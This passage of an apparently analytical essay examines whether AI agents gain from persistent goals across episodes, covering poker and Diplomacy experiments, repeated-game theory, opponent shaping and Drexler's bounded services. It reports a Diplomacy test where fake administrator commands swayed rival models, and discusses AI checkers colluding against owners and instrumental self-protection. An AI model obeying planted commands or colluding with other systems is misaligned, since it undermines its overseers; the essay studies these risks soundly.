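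A recent experiment at a six-player table points the same way. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization*, Xia, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict which of a few strategic situations it was in, such as a phase when opponents were adapting to it, and to play differently in each. Its opponents included other language models, programs trained by trial and error, and simple rule-based programs. Over 10,000 hands, the adaptive agent won 158 mbb/hand, while a program based on regret minimisation won 12. Xia and colleagues estimated that the adaptive agent was also more exploitable, with a worst-case opponent able to gain 5.2 mbb/hand against it and 3.8 against the regret-based program.

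There are reasons to be cautious about these figures, which fit the theory almost too neatly. Xia and colleagues give no standard errors next to the win rates. In the Pluribus match, the standard error over 10,000 hands would have been about 75 mbb/hand without the correction for luck. If both win rates here have errors of that size, the gap between them is less than one and a half standard errors. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in a game this large, so those numbers must be approximate too. The training also rewarded the agent for long-term returns as well as teaching it to adapt, so even if the gap is real, we can't tell how much of it came from adapting.

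### Why 100 hands prove little

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that some language models win chips from programs that don't play an equilibrium strategy but lose to programs that approximate one. Dai and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on two-player games of Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker with six cards, and Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Each model played 100 games against each program. NFSP, DQN and DMC learned by trial and error, and Dai and colleagues class them as non-equilibrium. CFR+ and DeepCFR use regret minimisation to aim for an equilibrium. The table gives the chips won or lost by the three OpenAI models.

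| Game | Opponent | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc | NFSP | 41.5 | 34 | 11 |
| Leduc | DQN | 60.5 | 53 | 20 |
| Leduc | DMC | −22 | −43 | −33.5 |
| Leduc | CFR+ | −24 | −8 | −8 |
| Texas | NFSP | 43 | −40.5 | −105 |
| Texas | DQN | 0 | −45.5 | 111 |
| Texas | DMC | −24 | −32 | −58 |
| Texas | DeepCFR | −205 | −167 | −117 |

Luck can easily outweigh skill over 100 games. In no-limit poker, for example, Libratus won its match by 147 mbb/hand over 120,000 hands, with a *p*-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/hand. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of hands, so over 100 hands the error would have been about 35 times larger, or 1,400 mbb/hand. A player with Libratus's advantage would expect to win 15 big blinds in 100 hands, with a standard error of 140, and would finish behind about 46% of the time. It would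 take roughly 35,000 hands for that advantage to reach two standard errors.

Luck matters less in Dai and colleagues' games because the bets are smaller. They also replayed each of 50 deals with the players' positions switched, which cancels some of the luck of the cards. But a player could still win or lose up to 99 chips in a single game of Texas hold'em, so o4-mini's gain of 111 chips against DQN and its loss of 105 against NFSP might each come from two big pots.

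The losses to the equilibrium programs are more convincing, because all eight models lost to both CFR+ and DeepCFR. They also agree with the GTO Wizard results, which rest on 5,000 hands per model. Dai and colleagues conclude that large enough models can exploit non-equilibrium opponents, but this is doubtful, because DMC is one of those opponents and it beat all eight models in both games. NFSP and DQN may have been weak players in Leduc hold'em, and a decent player can beat a weak one without noticing its habits. In Dai and colleagues' description of the task, a model acts on the history of the current game. There is no sign that it drew on earlier games, so the profits don't show how much memory helps.

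### Diaries in Diplomacy

Language models that play Diplomacy can keep written assessments of the other players. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiation, without special training. After each round of talks, a model summarises what the players agreed, lists the promises it intends to keep, updates its goals, and rates each rival on a five-step scale from enemy (−2) to ally (+2). It also keeps a private diary. According to its instructions, the model won't see the full conversation when it chooses its orders, so it has to include anything important in the summary.

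All these records last for one game, so they aren't memory across episodes. They do give the agent a running account of who has been friendly and who has lied, which Cicero's value function lacked. This should help, but Duffy and colleagues report no experiment comparing play with and without the diary, the goals or the ratings.

The closest test involved a different record, the orders that all players gave in earlier turns, which the software can show to a model. After noticing that this history tended to influence models, the researchers left it out of the instructions for choosing orders, and a larger share of the model's orders succeeded. An order counts as successful if it takes effect, whether or not it was wise. The test used a small model, Devstral-Small, which played all seven countries in repeated replays of a single turn. The result shows that a longer record can make a model play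 worse, at least if the model is weak and the record mostly distracts it, but it doesn't show that leaving out the record wins games.

Duffy and colleagues also suspected that good relationships can hurt a player's results. In their main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small. Their score adds the year a player survives to, the number of centres it holds and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.65 points more than Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 when the players could talk (*p* = 0.79), and 3.1 more when they couldn't (*p* = 0.021). Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take its neighbours' territory because it had stayed on unusually good terms with them.

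Talking may have made no difference to o3's lead. The two *p*-values imply standard errors of about 2.4 and 1.3 points, so the change from 0.65 to 3.1 has a standard error of about 2.8, which is larger than the change itself.

Stored ratings also give opponents something to manipulate. In another experiment, all six rivals began by rating Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey was told to win them over in one round of messages. Lies improved a rival's rating of Turkey in 11% of attempts. Messages containing a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey did so in 31%. A single small model, Mistral-Small, played all the rivals, and stronger models might be harder to fool. The experiment did not measure what the rivals did next, so it is unclear how much the better ratings helped Turkey.

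Language models can talk about future games even when they will remember nothing of the current one. In one game o3, as Russia, had nearly eliminated Kimi-K2, as Turkey. It offered Turkey an honourable exit if Turkey disbanded its last fleet, and promised that Turkey would be "not pestered in any future games". Kimi-K2 accepted and volunteered information about Italy's plans. Neither model carried anything over to another game, so the promise was empty. It presumably came from the way people talk when they expect to meet again.

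### Carrying lessons from one negotiation to the next

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) offers a cleaner test of memory across episodes. In its benchmark, six invented countries negotiate tariffs and market shares. The software carries out signed agreements as far as exporters have enough goods to deliver. Each episode lasts five simulated years, at the end of which the software scores each country's economy on an index.

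Kong and colleagues built TACTIC, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. TACTIC records the deals it signed and what they delivered, profiles each counterpart's reliability and willingness to concede, and revises its strategy after each episode. The researchers ran it through 20 consecutive episodes against an opponent with a fixed method, and did the same with a control version that had the same parts but lost its records after each episode. They repeated the whole sequence three times.

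| | Average index, episodes 1–3 | Average index, episodes 18–20 |
|---|---|---|
| TACTIC with its records | 58.2 | 73.2 |
| TACTIC with records erased after each episode | 58.4 | 65.2 |

The two versions started level, and by the end the one that remembered its opponents was 8 points ahead. It aimed only at a good index in the current episode. The two versions differ only in what they carry over, so they allow a comparison that the Pluribus and Libratus matches couldn't provide.

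The result is still rather weak. With three repetitions, each average in the table comes from only nine episodes. The control version also improved by almost 7 points, although it had nothing to learn from. The later episodes may have been easier, since both versions faced the same sequence. But chance could also have produced much of the rise, and if so, it could have produced much of the 8-point gap too. TACTIC also keeps records about things other than its opponents. Some of the gain may have come from learning which exporters run out of goods, which would be useful against any opponent.

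The opponent in these episodes never changed its method, so TACTIC was like Ann playing Paper against a Bob who never notices. TACTIC might have lost points with the same habits against an opponent that also kept records.

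## When does it pay to care about later games?

An agent benefits from caring about later games only if its current actions can affect them. Otherwise, an agent that treats each game separately does as well as one that plans across all of them.

### When each episode stands alone

Suppose Ann will play 100 episodes and wants the highest total score. Nothing she does in one episode changes how the next one starts, what she knows at that point, or how the other players behave. Let *V*ₖ be the highest expected score she can reach in episode *k*. The proof that she doesn't need to plan ahead takes three steps:

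1. Since earlier play changes nothing, *V*ₖ is the same number whatever Ann did before episode *k*.
2. No plan can therefore expect more than *V*ₖ from episode *k*, or more than *V*₁ + *V*₂ + … + *V*₁₀₀ in total.
3. If Ann simply maximises her score in each episode, she expects *V*ₖ from each one, so she reaches that total.

The result also holds if Ann gives later episodes less weight, because the same weights then apply to the limit in step 2 and to her score in step 3.

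Maximizing winnings in each game separately can fail when resources carry over from one game to the next. Suppose Ann has $1,000, and she will earn $3,000 from ordinary hands over the rest of the month as long as she has money to play. Someone offers her a coin toss that wins $1,100 or loses $1,000. The toss is worth $50 on average, so a one-episode agent takes it. But half the time Ann would go broke and miss the $3,000, so the toss costs her an average of $1,500 in later earnings.

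Treating each game separately can also fail when opponents learn. If Ann makes a hopeless bluff that costs her $50, the others may call her strong hands more often afterwards. If that earns her an extra $5 a hand for the next 20 hands, she comes out $50 ahead. Her reputation can have the same effect on people who have only heard about her.

Ann's own knowledge can link episodes too. She might pay $20 to call a bet she expects to lose, just to see what her opponent was holding. An agent that remembers earlier hands but cares only about the current one would use this information if it came free, but wouldn't pay for it.

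The proof also assumes that Ann's result is the sum of her scores. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that in the tournament Cicero won, people could play up to six games and only their best three counted. Suppose a cautious player scores 26% in every game, while a reckless one scores 45% or 5% with equal probability. The reckless player averages 25% per game, but their best three of six games average about 39%. A player who maximised the expected score of each game would play cautiously and usually finish behind the reckless player.

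Brown and Sandholm considered a similar problem when they offered Ferguson and Elias a bonus for whoever did better against Pluribus. They argue that neither man had a reason to gamble or to play safe, because neither knew the other's score and the researchers corrected the results for luck.

### Repeating a two-player zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, repetition doesn't raise the average score a player can guarantee. Let *v* be the value of a single round to Ann, so that her equilibrium strategy earns her at least *v* per round on average. If Bob plays his equilibrium strategy in every round, she averages at most *v*, even if she plans across rounds. So the most she can guarantee over *n* rounds is *nv* on average, and she can do that by treating each round separately.

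In the 1960s, the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied an exception, in which one player has private information that lasts from round to round. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a prize is on the left or the right for all 100 rounds, and only Ann learns the result. In each round, she searches one side while Bob guards one. She takes a point from him if she searches the side with the prize while he guards the other. Bob sees where she searches, but nobody counts the points until the end.

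In a single round, Ann should go straight to the prize. Bob has to guess, so she scores half a point on average. But if she does this in the first of 100 rounds and Bob knows how she plays, he can guard that side for the other 99, which leaves her with an expected total of half a point.

Ann does much better if she ignores what she knows and picks a side at random each round. She is then on the correct side half the time, and Bob is guarding the other side half of those times, so she averages a quarter of a point per round, or 25 points in all. (She can use her secret in the last round, when she has nothing left to protect, for another quarter of a point.)

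Even in a two-player zero-sum game, a player can gain a great deal from caring about later rounds if it has private information that carries over into them. In poker, players keep the same private cards through four betting rounds, and Pluribus has to avoid revealing its cards too early. It can do this as a one-episode agent because its episode is the whole hand. Everyone gets new cards for the next hand, so this private information doesn't carry over from one hand to another.

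### The prisoner's dilemma

In many games, both players can gain by cooperating. The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives Ann's points first, then Bob's.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for her either way, and the same is true for Bob. Two one-episode agents both defect and get 1 point each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

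Now suppose they play again and again, and Ann gives each round δ times as much weight as the one before. This *discount factor* can represent impatience or the chance that there will be another round. Bob cooperates until Ann defects, and from then on he always defects. If Ann always cooperates, her total is

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If she defects at once, she gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, a total of

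5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is what Ann gains by defecting once, and the denominator is the 5 points she gets in that round minus the 1 point she gets in each later round. With δ = 0.9, lasting cooperation is worth 30 points to her, while defecting is worth 5 + 9 = 14 if Bob defects in every later round. If both players defect from the start, each gets 10.

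The threshold depends on how Bob reacts. If he plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating first and then copying Ann's last move, she can defect and then regain his cooperation by cooperating once. Cooperating is then worthwhile for her only if her discount factor is at least two thirds.

Whether this gives patient agents a competitive advantage depends on how the competition is scored. When Ann defects against a cooperative Bob, she gets 14 points and he gets 9, so she beats him head to head. But agents like Bob get 30 each when they meet each other. Suppose a share *x* of the population plays like Bob, everyone else always defects, and players meet at random. Bob's type averages 30*x* + 9(1 − *x*) and the defectors average 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*). Bob's type does better whenever *x* exceeds 1/17 (about 6%).

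### What patience makes possible

Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it. Always defecting remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, because neither gains by changing strategy alone. More generally, by the *folk theorem*, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average scores the game allows, as long as each gets more than they could guarantee alone. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee 1 point per round by always defecting.

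Some of these arrangements are very unfair. Suppose Ann announces that she will defect in odd rounds and cooperate in even ones as long as Bob always cooperates, and that if he refuses, she will defect forever. Under this arrangement, Ann averages 4 points per round and Bob 1.5. With δ = 0.9, it is worth about 40 points to her and 14 to him. If Bob believes her threat, he should accept, because refusing would leave him with 10.

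A one-episode agent in Bob's place would refuse, because it gains a point by defecting in the first round and doesn't care what it loses later. If Ann knows that Bob is such an agent, her threat is useless, and both will probably defect and get 10 points each. Others can pressure an agent that does care about later rounds into giving up some of what it gains from cooperation.

### The last round and the value of a reputation

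Cooperation is harder to sustain when everyone knows which round is the last. Suppose Ann and Bob will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, defecting can't hurt either of them later, so both defect. Since cooperating in the ninth can't change what happens in the tenth, they defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth, and so on back to the first. Even if both players are perfectly patient, when each is certain that the other reasons this way, they end up with 10 points each instead of the 30 they could have earned by cooperating in every round.

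The argument depends on the single-round prisoner's dilemma having only one equilibrium. If the last round had a good equilibrium and a bad one, the players could reward earlier cooperation by playing the good one and punish betrayal by playing the bad one.

It also depends on certainty. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that slight doubt about the other player's character can restore cooperation for most of a long series. To see why, suppose Ann thinks there is a small probability *p* that Bob is stubborn, meaning that he cooperates until she defects and then never cooperates again. Assume the worst about an ordinary Bob, that he defects from the start. Ann could defect throughout. Or she could give him a chance by cooperating until he defects, and defecting in the tenth round in any case. Her totals over ten rounds, without discounting, are:

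| | Bob is stubborn | Bob is ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Ann defects throughout | 14 | 10 |
| Ann gives him a chance | 32 | 9 |

By giving Bob a chance, Ann gains 18 points if he is stubborn and loses 1 point if he isn't. If *p* is the probability that he is stubborn, this is worthwhile when 18*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/19 (about 5%). Over 100 rounds, a probability of just over 0.5% is enough.

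An ordinary Bob can work this out too. If he defects in the first round, he gets 5 points and then 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. If he acts like a stubborn player for nine rounds, he gets at least 28, even if Ann defects in the tenth, so he has a strong reason to pretend. The pretence gets harder to keep up towards the end, because each player wants to defect just before the other does. Kreps and his colleagues used tit-for-tat as the possible character and proved that the number of rounds with any defection has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the series. In a long enough series, the players therefore cooperate most of the time.

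A one-episode agent in Bob's position would take the 5 points at once. Bob's reputation matters to him only because he cares about later rounds, and only if Ann remembers what he did and recognises him. The result also depends on what kind of player Ann thinks Bob might be. If she suspected that he might be someone who always defects, imitating that player would not restore cooperation.

### Steering opponents who are still learning

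A patient agent can also try to change how an opponent learns, a technique called *opponent shaping*. In the experiments below, the opponent is usually a *naive learner*, which adjusts its policy slightly after each episode in the direction that would have raised its own score, as if the other player would never change. A naive learner is therefore a one-episode agent that learns from experience but doesn't consider what its behaviour teaches others.

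Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA that takes the opponent's next learning step into account. If *x* is Ann's policy and *y* is Bob's, LOLA assumes that Bob's policy after his next step will be

*y*′ = *y* + η · ∂*V*(Bob)/∂*y*

Here *V*(Bob) is Bob's expected score and η is the size of his step. A naive Ann would adjust *x* to improve her score against *y*. With LOLA, she adjusts *x* to improve her score against *y*′, which depends on *x*.

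For example, Ann can make Bob more cooperative by playing tit-for-tat. In the game above, Bob loses at most 2 points in the current round by cooperating. But Ann then cooperates in the next round, which gains him at least 3 points, or 2.7 with a discount factor of 0.9. So Bob gradually learns to cooperate, although he is only trying to raise his own score.

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) presented M-FOS, which looks much further ahead. In the paper's simple two-choice games, M-FOS trained on series of 100 episodes to maximise its total score over the series, with later episodes weighted slightly less. After each episode, it chose its policy for the next one while its opponent took another learning step. Maximising that total is a persistent goal in the sense used here.

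Both teams used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

| Agent | Opponent | Agent's average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
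| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The first, second and fourth rows come from Foerster and colleagues, and the others from Lu and colleagues.

M-FOS beat the naive learner by a wide margin by repeatedly changing its policy before the learner could adapt. It first played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated often enough. It then alternated between defection and a policy close to *extortion*, which leaves the opponent better off cooperating but gives the extorter most of the gain. The learner scored −2.14, which is worse than it would have done by always defecting, since that can't score below −2.

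The longer horizon probably explains much of M-FOS's lead over LOLA. LOLA did much worse even though it had an exact model of how the naive learner would update, which M-FOS lacked. Lu and colleagues also suspect that LOLA's short horizon was the cause. The two methods also differ in how they search for a good policy, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the horizon.

The result is similar in matching pennies, a two-player zero-sum game. Each player chooses heads or tails, and one player wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. M-FOS averaged 0.20 points per round against a naive learner, while LOLA averaged 0.02. This doesn't contradict the result about repeated zero-sum games, because the learner could have broken even by choosing at random every time.

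In these games M-FOS could see the policy its opponent had just used, which a real competitor rarely can. But it also did well in the Coin Game, where it saw only its opponent's past actions. Two players collect coins on a small grid and get a point for each one, but when a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. M-FOS averaged 44 points and its opponent −25, while two ordinary learners averaged about 4 each.

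### When both players try to steer

Two agents that shape each other may end up cooperating, as the last two rows of the table show. Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA agents learned policies consistent with tit-for-tat in 81% of cases. They also tested a more advanced version that expects its opponent to use LOLA. It gained nothing against ordinary LOLA, and both players did slightly worse. They took this as a hopeful sign that LOLA would be hard to exploit, but warned that an opponent using a broader search might still exploit it.

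Lu and colleagues later found one. They trained M-FOS with two different algorithms and reported the better result for each opponent. The version that learned by small policy updates only matched LOLA, with both scoring about −1.0. The version trained with a genetic algorithm, which tries many random variations and keeps the best, scored −0.73, while LOLA scored −2.09.

LOLA is vulnerable because it assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, even when the opponent also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since LOLA agents act as if they can shape others without having to adapt to being shaped themselves. The assumption can lead to heavy losses in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In Lu and colleagues' version, both players lose 100 points if they crash. Each LOLA agent went straight to try to force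 the other to swerve, and they averaged about −86 points, while two naive learners averaged zero. So an agent can lose a great deal by trying to influence its opponent's future behaviour if the opponent is trying to do the same.

### Shaping between language models

Language models can shape each other in simple games too. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of agents based on Gemma 2 (about two billion parameters). Each agent gave its move as a single word or letter. A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds each. The naive learner updated after every episode to improve its score per episode. The shaper updated only after the whole trial, to maximise its total score, and could see a running count of how often each outcome had occurred in all the episodes so far.

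In their prisoner's dilemma, each player scored 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 4 and the cooperator 0. The shaping results below are per-round averages over five training runs.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
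| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper got almost the maximum of 4 points. It did this by cooperating less and less often while keeping the learner cooperative, until it was defecting nearly all the time. The result was about the same whether the learner started out cooperating roughly 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

The matching pennies result is less impressive than it looks. At the normal learning rate, two naive learners settled into predictable choices, so the researchers cut the rate to a tenth for this game. This left the shaper's rate more than twice the learner's, and an opponent that changes slowly is easier to exploit. This objection doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where the learner's rate was ten times the shaper's.

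The shaper had both a persistent goal and memory across episodes, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from the goal. One experiment tested whether extra information alone would be enough by giving one of two naive learners a summary of the earlier rounds. Both still scored 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma. But the summary was erased after every episode, so that learner had neither memory across episodes nor a reason to care about later ones. A better control would keep the memory and score each episode separately.

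Shaping can also help the opponent. In the stag hunt, two players do best if they both hunt a stag, but hunting a hare is safer. Two naive learners settled on hares in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 points each. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96 out of a possible 4. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that the shaper got 6 points for mutual cooperation. The shaper then taught the learner to cooperate, which raised the learner's score from 1.00 to 2.86.

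These experiments are the clearest evidence so far that persistent goals can give an agent a large competitive advantage. But the losers were vulnerable because they kept learning in a predictable way. A program with a fixed policy, like Pluribus, can't be taught to cooperate with someone who exploits it. The games also have only two players and two moves. The language model was small and chose its moves without first reasoning in writing, and a more capable model might notice what the shaper was doing.

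### What the Pluribus and Cicero trials left out

Both trials removed most of the ways one game could affect later ones, though the poker matches left more of them in place. A professional could have given up chips in one hand to learn how Pluribus played, then used that information later. But nobody could gain by building a reputation with Pluribus, and in the matches against five copies of it, the human had no other opponents. A version of Pluribus with a persistent goal could have tried to influence how the professionals played against it in later hands, but nobody tested one.

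The Diplomacy league hid usernames during play, and Cicero used more than one account. One player said in a chat after a game that one of these accounts might be a program, but the suspicion didn't spread to the other players. Even if it had, they couldn't have picked out Cicero during their next game.

| Possible link between episodes | Pluribus matches | Cicero's league games | Advantage of persistent goals that could not appear |
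|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Every player began each hand with $10,000 | Every game began from the same position in 1901 | Saving resources for later episodes, in either trial |
| Private information | Players got new cards for each hand | Everyone saw the whole board, and plans made in private ended with the game | Hiding a secret in one episode to use it in another, in either trial |
| Opponents who learn | The professionals could study the program, but it didn't learn from them | Players could improve in general, but couldn't track one opponent | Steering Pluribus's learning in poker, or a known rival's in Diplomacy |
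| Reputation | The professionals could recognise everyone, but Pluribus remembered nobody | Players couldn't recognise one another during play | Building an image with Pluribus in poker, or a name for honesty in Diplomacy |
| Lasting cooperation | The organisers asked players not to collude | Former allies couldn't find each other in the next game | Returning favours or punishing betrayal in a later episode, in either trial |

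## Can agents that care about one episode compete for an owner with long-term aims?

An agent that cares about only one episode can serve an owner who cares about many, if the owner scores each episode partly on the situation it leaves behind. A shop that wants to keep its customers for decades could use a sales program that cares only about today's score, as long as the score drops whenever a customer leaves angry. Competition might then favour owners with long-term aims without favouring AI systems that have such aims. Whether this works depends mostly on how well owners can set the scores, and on whether a program trained this way cares only about its score in the current episode.

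### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI can become extremely capable without being a single agent with far-reaching goals. He expects developers to build a growing collection of services, each of which does a particular job, such as translating a book or designing a spacecraft, within limits on time and resources. One service would develop new services, so the collection could expand to cover whatever people want done.

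Drexler is partly responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a wide range of goals would give an AI system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Drexler points out that this applies only to goals that concern the future. Google's translation system aims only to translate the current sentence, so gathering computers for later sentences would be wasted effort. Training the system harder for its task should make it less likely to spend effort on anything else. He thinks management can also be broken into bounded tasks, such as learning what users want, choosing systems for a job and checking the quality of the results. Armies and companies compete for these results, and he sees no practical reason for them to prefer a system that also has wide-ranging aims of its own.

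Strategy looks like the hardest case for this view, because its decisions have consequences for years. Drexler expects competition to push people to hand over tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, where a human would be too slow. But strategic decisions usually allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a human to choose from. The United States planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy provides for an immediate counterstrike. In an emergency, a leader could glance at a list of good options and choose one by intuition. Drexler also expects senior people to keep their authority, because giving it up would bring growing risks and only small benefits.

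Drexler sees a safety advantage in systems that don't remember earlier tasks. An owner who uses several AI systems to check one another's work has to worry that they might collude. Drexler argues that collusion is easier among a few similar systems that meet repeatedly and can see what the others did. It is harder among diverse systems that each make a single decision with no knowledge of previous ones. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma, agents that care about later rounds can keep up cooperation, while one-episode agents can't. If that cooperation would come at the owner's expense, the owner is better off with one-episode agents.

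Drexler thinks people will probably build agents with open-ended goals unless someone actively prevents it. He also accepts that a group of bounded services might behave like an agent in ways its designers never intended. His example is a system with internet access whose objective is to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid.

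His argument is mostly about how engineers divide up work. He makes a decent case that a competitor could do without agents that have persistent goals, but he reports no contest between a set of bounded services and a unified agent, so we can't infer from his argument which would win.

### How much is there to gain from planning far ahead?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman question whether long-term planning would give AI systems much of an edge. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI systems. They expect the AI engineers to be far better than human ones, but doubt that the AI chief executive would have a large advantage over the human one.

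Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the distant future is hard to predict however clever you are. A sophisticated weather model predicts the next few days much better than a simple one, but the difference shrinks with time, until neither does better than the average for the season. They think business and politics are similar, because so many people are reacting to one another. An elaborate ten-year plan with a branch for every possible response would soon be useless.

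Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term strategy is hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. It will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts, so on the longer task it will rarely get a reward to learn from. Developers can reduce this difficulty by rewarding intermediate progress. Trial-and-error learning also had few successes outside games when Barak and Edelman wrote, but developers have since used it widely to train language models.

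Barak and Edelman's most concrete evidence comes from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2, but the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that the ability to process information, which they see as AI's main potential advantage, matters less for long-term decisions than for medicine or engineering.

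I would put little weight on these figures in either direction.

The same data show that chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in firms of 10 to 24 people to 0.85 in the largest group. This suggests that the ability makes some difference to running a company. The scores also cover only the human range, and the effect might be different for a system far outside it.

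Barak and Edelman use "long-term" for goals that require planning across many years and many people, which isn't the same as a persistent goal. A long task can fit into one episode. The trade agents that Kong and colleagues tested planned over five simulated years, but aimed only for a good score at the end. A persistent goal can also involve hardly any planning. A shopkeeper who gives a refund today to keep a customer doesn't need to predict what the customer will buy years from now.

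So the argument from unpredictability is much stronger against elaborate plans than against caring about later episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann gets 30 points instead of 14 by following a one-sentence rule. If persistent goals do give an agent an advantage, much of it may come from simple rules like this one, which an owner can try to supply without giving the agent a persistent goal.

### Putting a value on how an episode ends

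The owner can do this by adding a *continuation value* to the agent's score, an estimate of what the situation at the end of the episode is worth for later ones. If the agent earns *u* in the episode and leaves the owner in situation *s*, its score is

*u* + δ · *W*(*s*)

Here *W*(*s*) is the continuation value, and δ is the weight that the owner gives to the next episode compared with this one.

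Suppose Ann sends a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for her, one round at a time, against a Bob who cooperates until her side defects and never again afterwards. With δ = 0.9, being in good standing with Bob is worth 30 points to her, because she can get 3 points a round from then on. Being in bad standing is worth 10. The program compares two scores:

- Cooperate: 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30
- Defect: 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14

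It cooperates, although its calculation stops at the end of the round. Without the second term, it would compare 3 with 5 and defect.

The same method works for money. In the earlier coin toss, the program either wins $1,100 or loses $1,000, and losing leaves it broke, so it misses $3,000 of later earnings. Refusing the toss scores $3,000. Accepting scores ½ × ($1,100 + $3,000) + ½ × (−$1,000), or $1,550, so the program refuses.

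In general, if *W* gives the most the owner can expect from later episodes, the action with the highest score is also best for the owner's long-run total. Cicero's value function served a similar purpose between the turns of a single game.

The values often don't need to be accurate. Ann's program will cooperate as long as her estimate of the gap between good and bad standing is at least 2/0.9, or about 2.2 points. The real gap is 20, so she could underestimate it by almost 90% and still get the right behaviour. She has less room for error when the temptation to defect is larger. If defecting against a cooperative Bob earned 20 points instead of 5, her estimate would have to be at least 17/0.9, or about 18.9, and an underestimate of 6% would make the program defect.

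As long as *W* covers everything that matters, the program behaves as if it had a persistent goal. But if Ann sets *W* to zero, it has no reason to care about Bob's next move. It also has no reason to look for ways of affecting later rounds that *W* doesn't reward, or to make sure that Ann still uses it tomorrow. An agent that cared about the later rounds themselves would have all these reasons.

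### Firms with short-lived members

Economists have studied a similar arrangement in firms, whose reputations can long outlast the people who work there. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, separated the lasting entity that customers trust from the individuals behind it. In a simple version of his model, each seller is in business for one period. He can buy an established name when he starts and sell it when he retires, but cheating a customer makes the name worthless.

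Suppose a seller can earn $3,000 honestly or $5,000 by cheating, and can sell his firm's name for $4,000 if he hasn't cheated. Honesty earns him $7,000 in total, so he stays honest, as he would at any resale price above $2,000. He doesn't need to care what happens after he retires, because the resale price gives him a continuation value by turning the firm's future into money he receives now.

The arrangement works only if there is always a next buyer. If everyone knows which seller will be the last, he will cheat because he can't resell the name. Customers therefore won't trust him, so he won't buy the name. The seller before him then can't resell it either and will also cheat. The same reasoning applies to every earlier seller, just as it rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

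Reputations that people can buy may also end up with the wrong people. In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) modelled a market in which customers can't see when a firm changes hands. Names are then always worth trading, but there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, he showed that the chance to sell a good name can make people work hard until the end of their careers, and that the market can collapse if changes of ownership become public. But Hakenes and Peitz (2004) described a market in which customers see the change and, in equilibrium, still trust the new owner, so good names keep their value.

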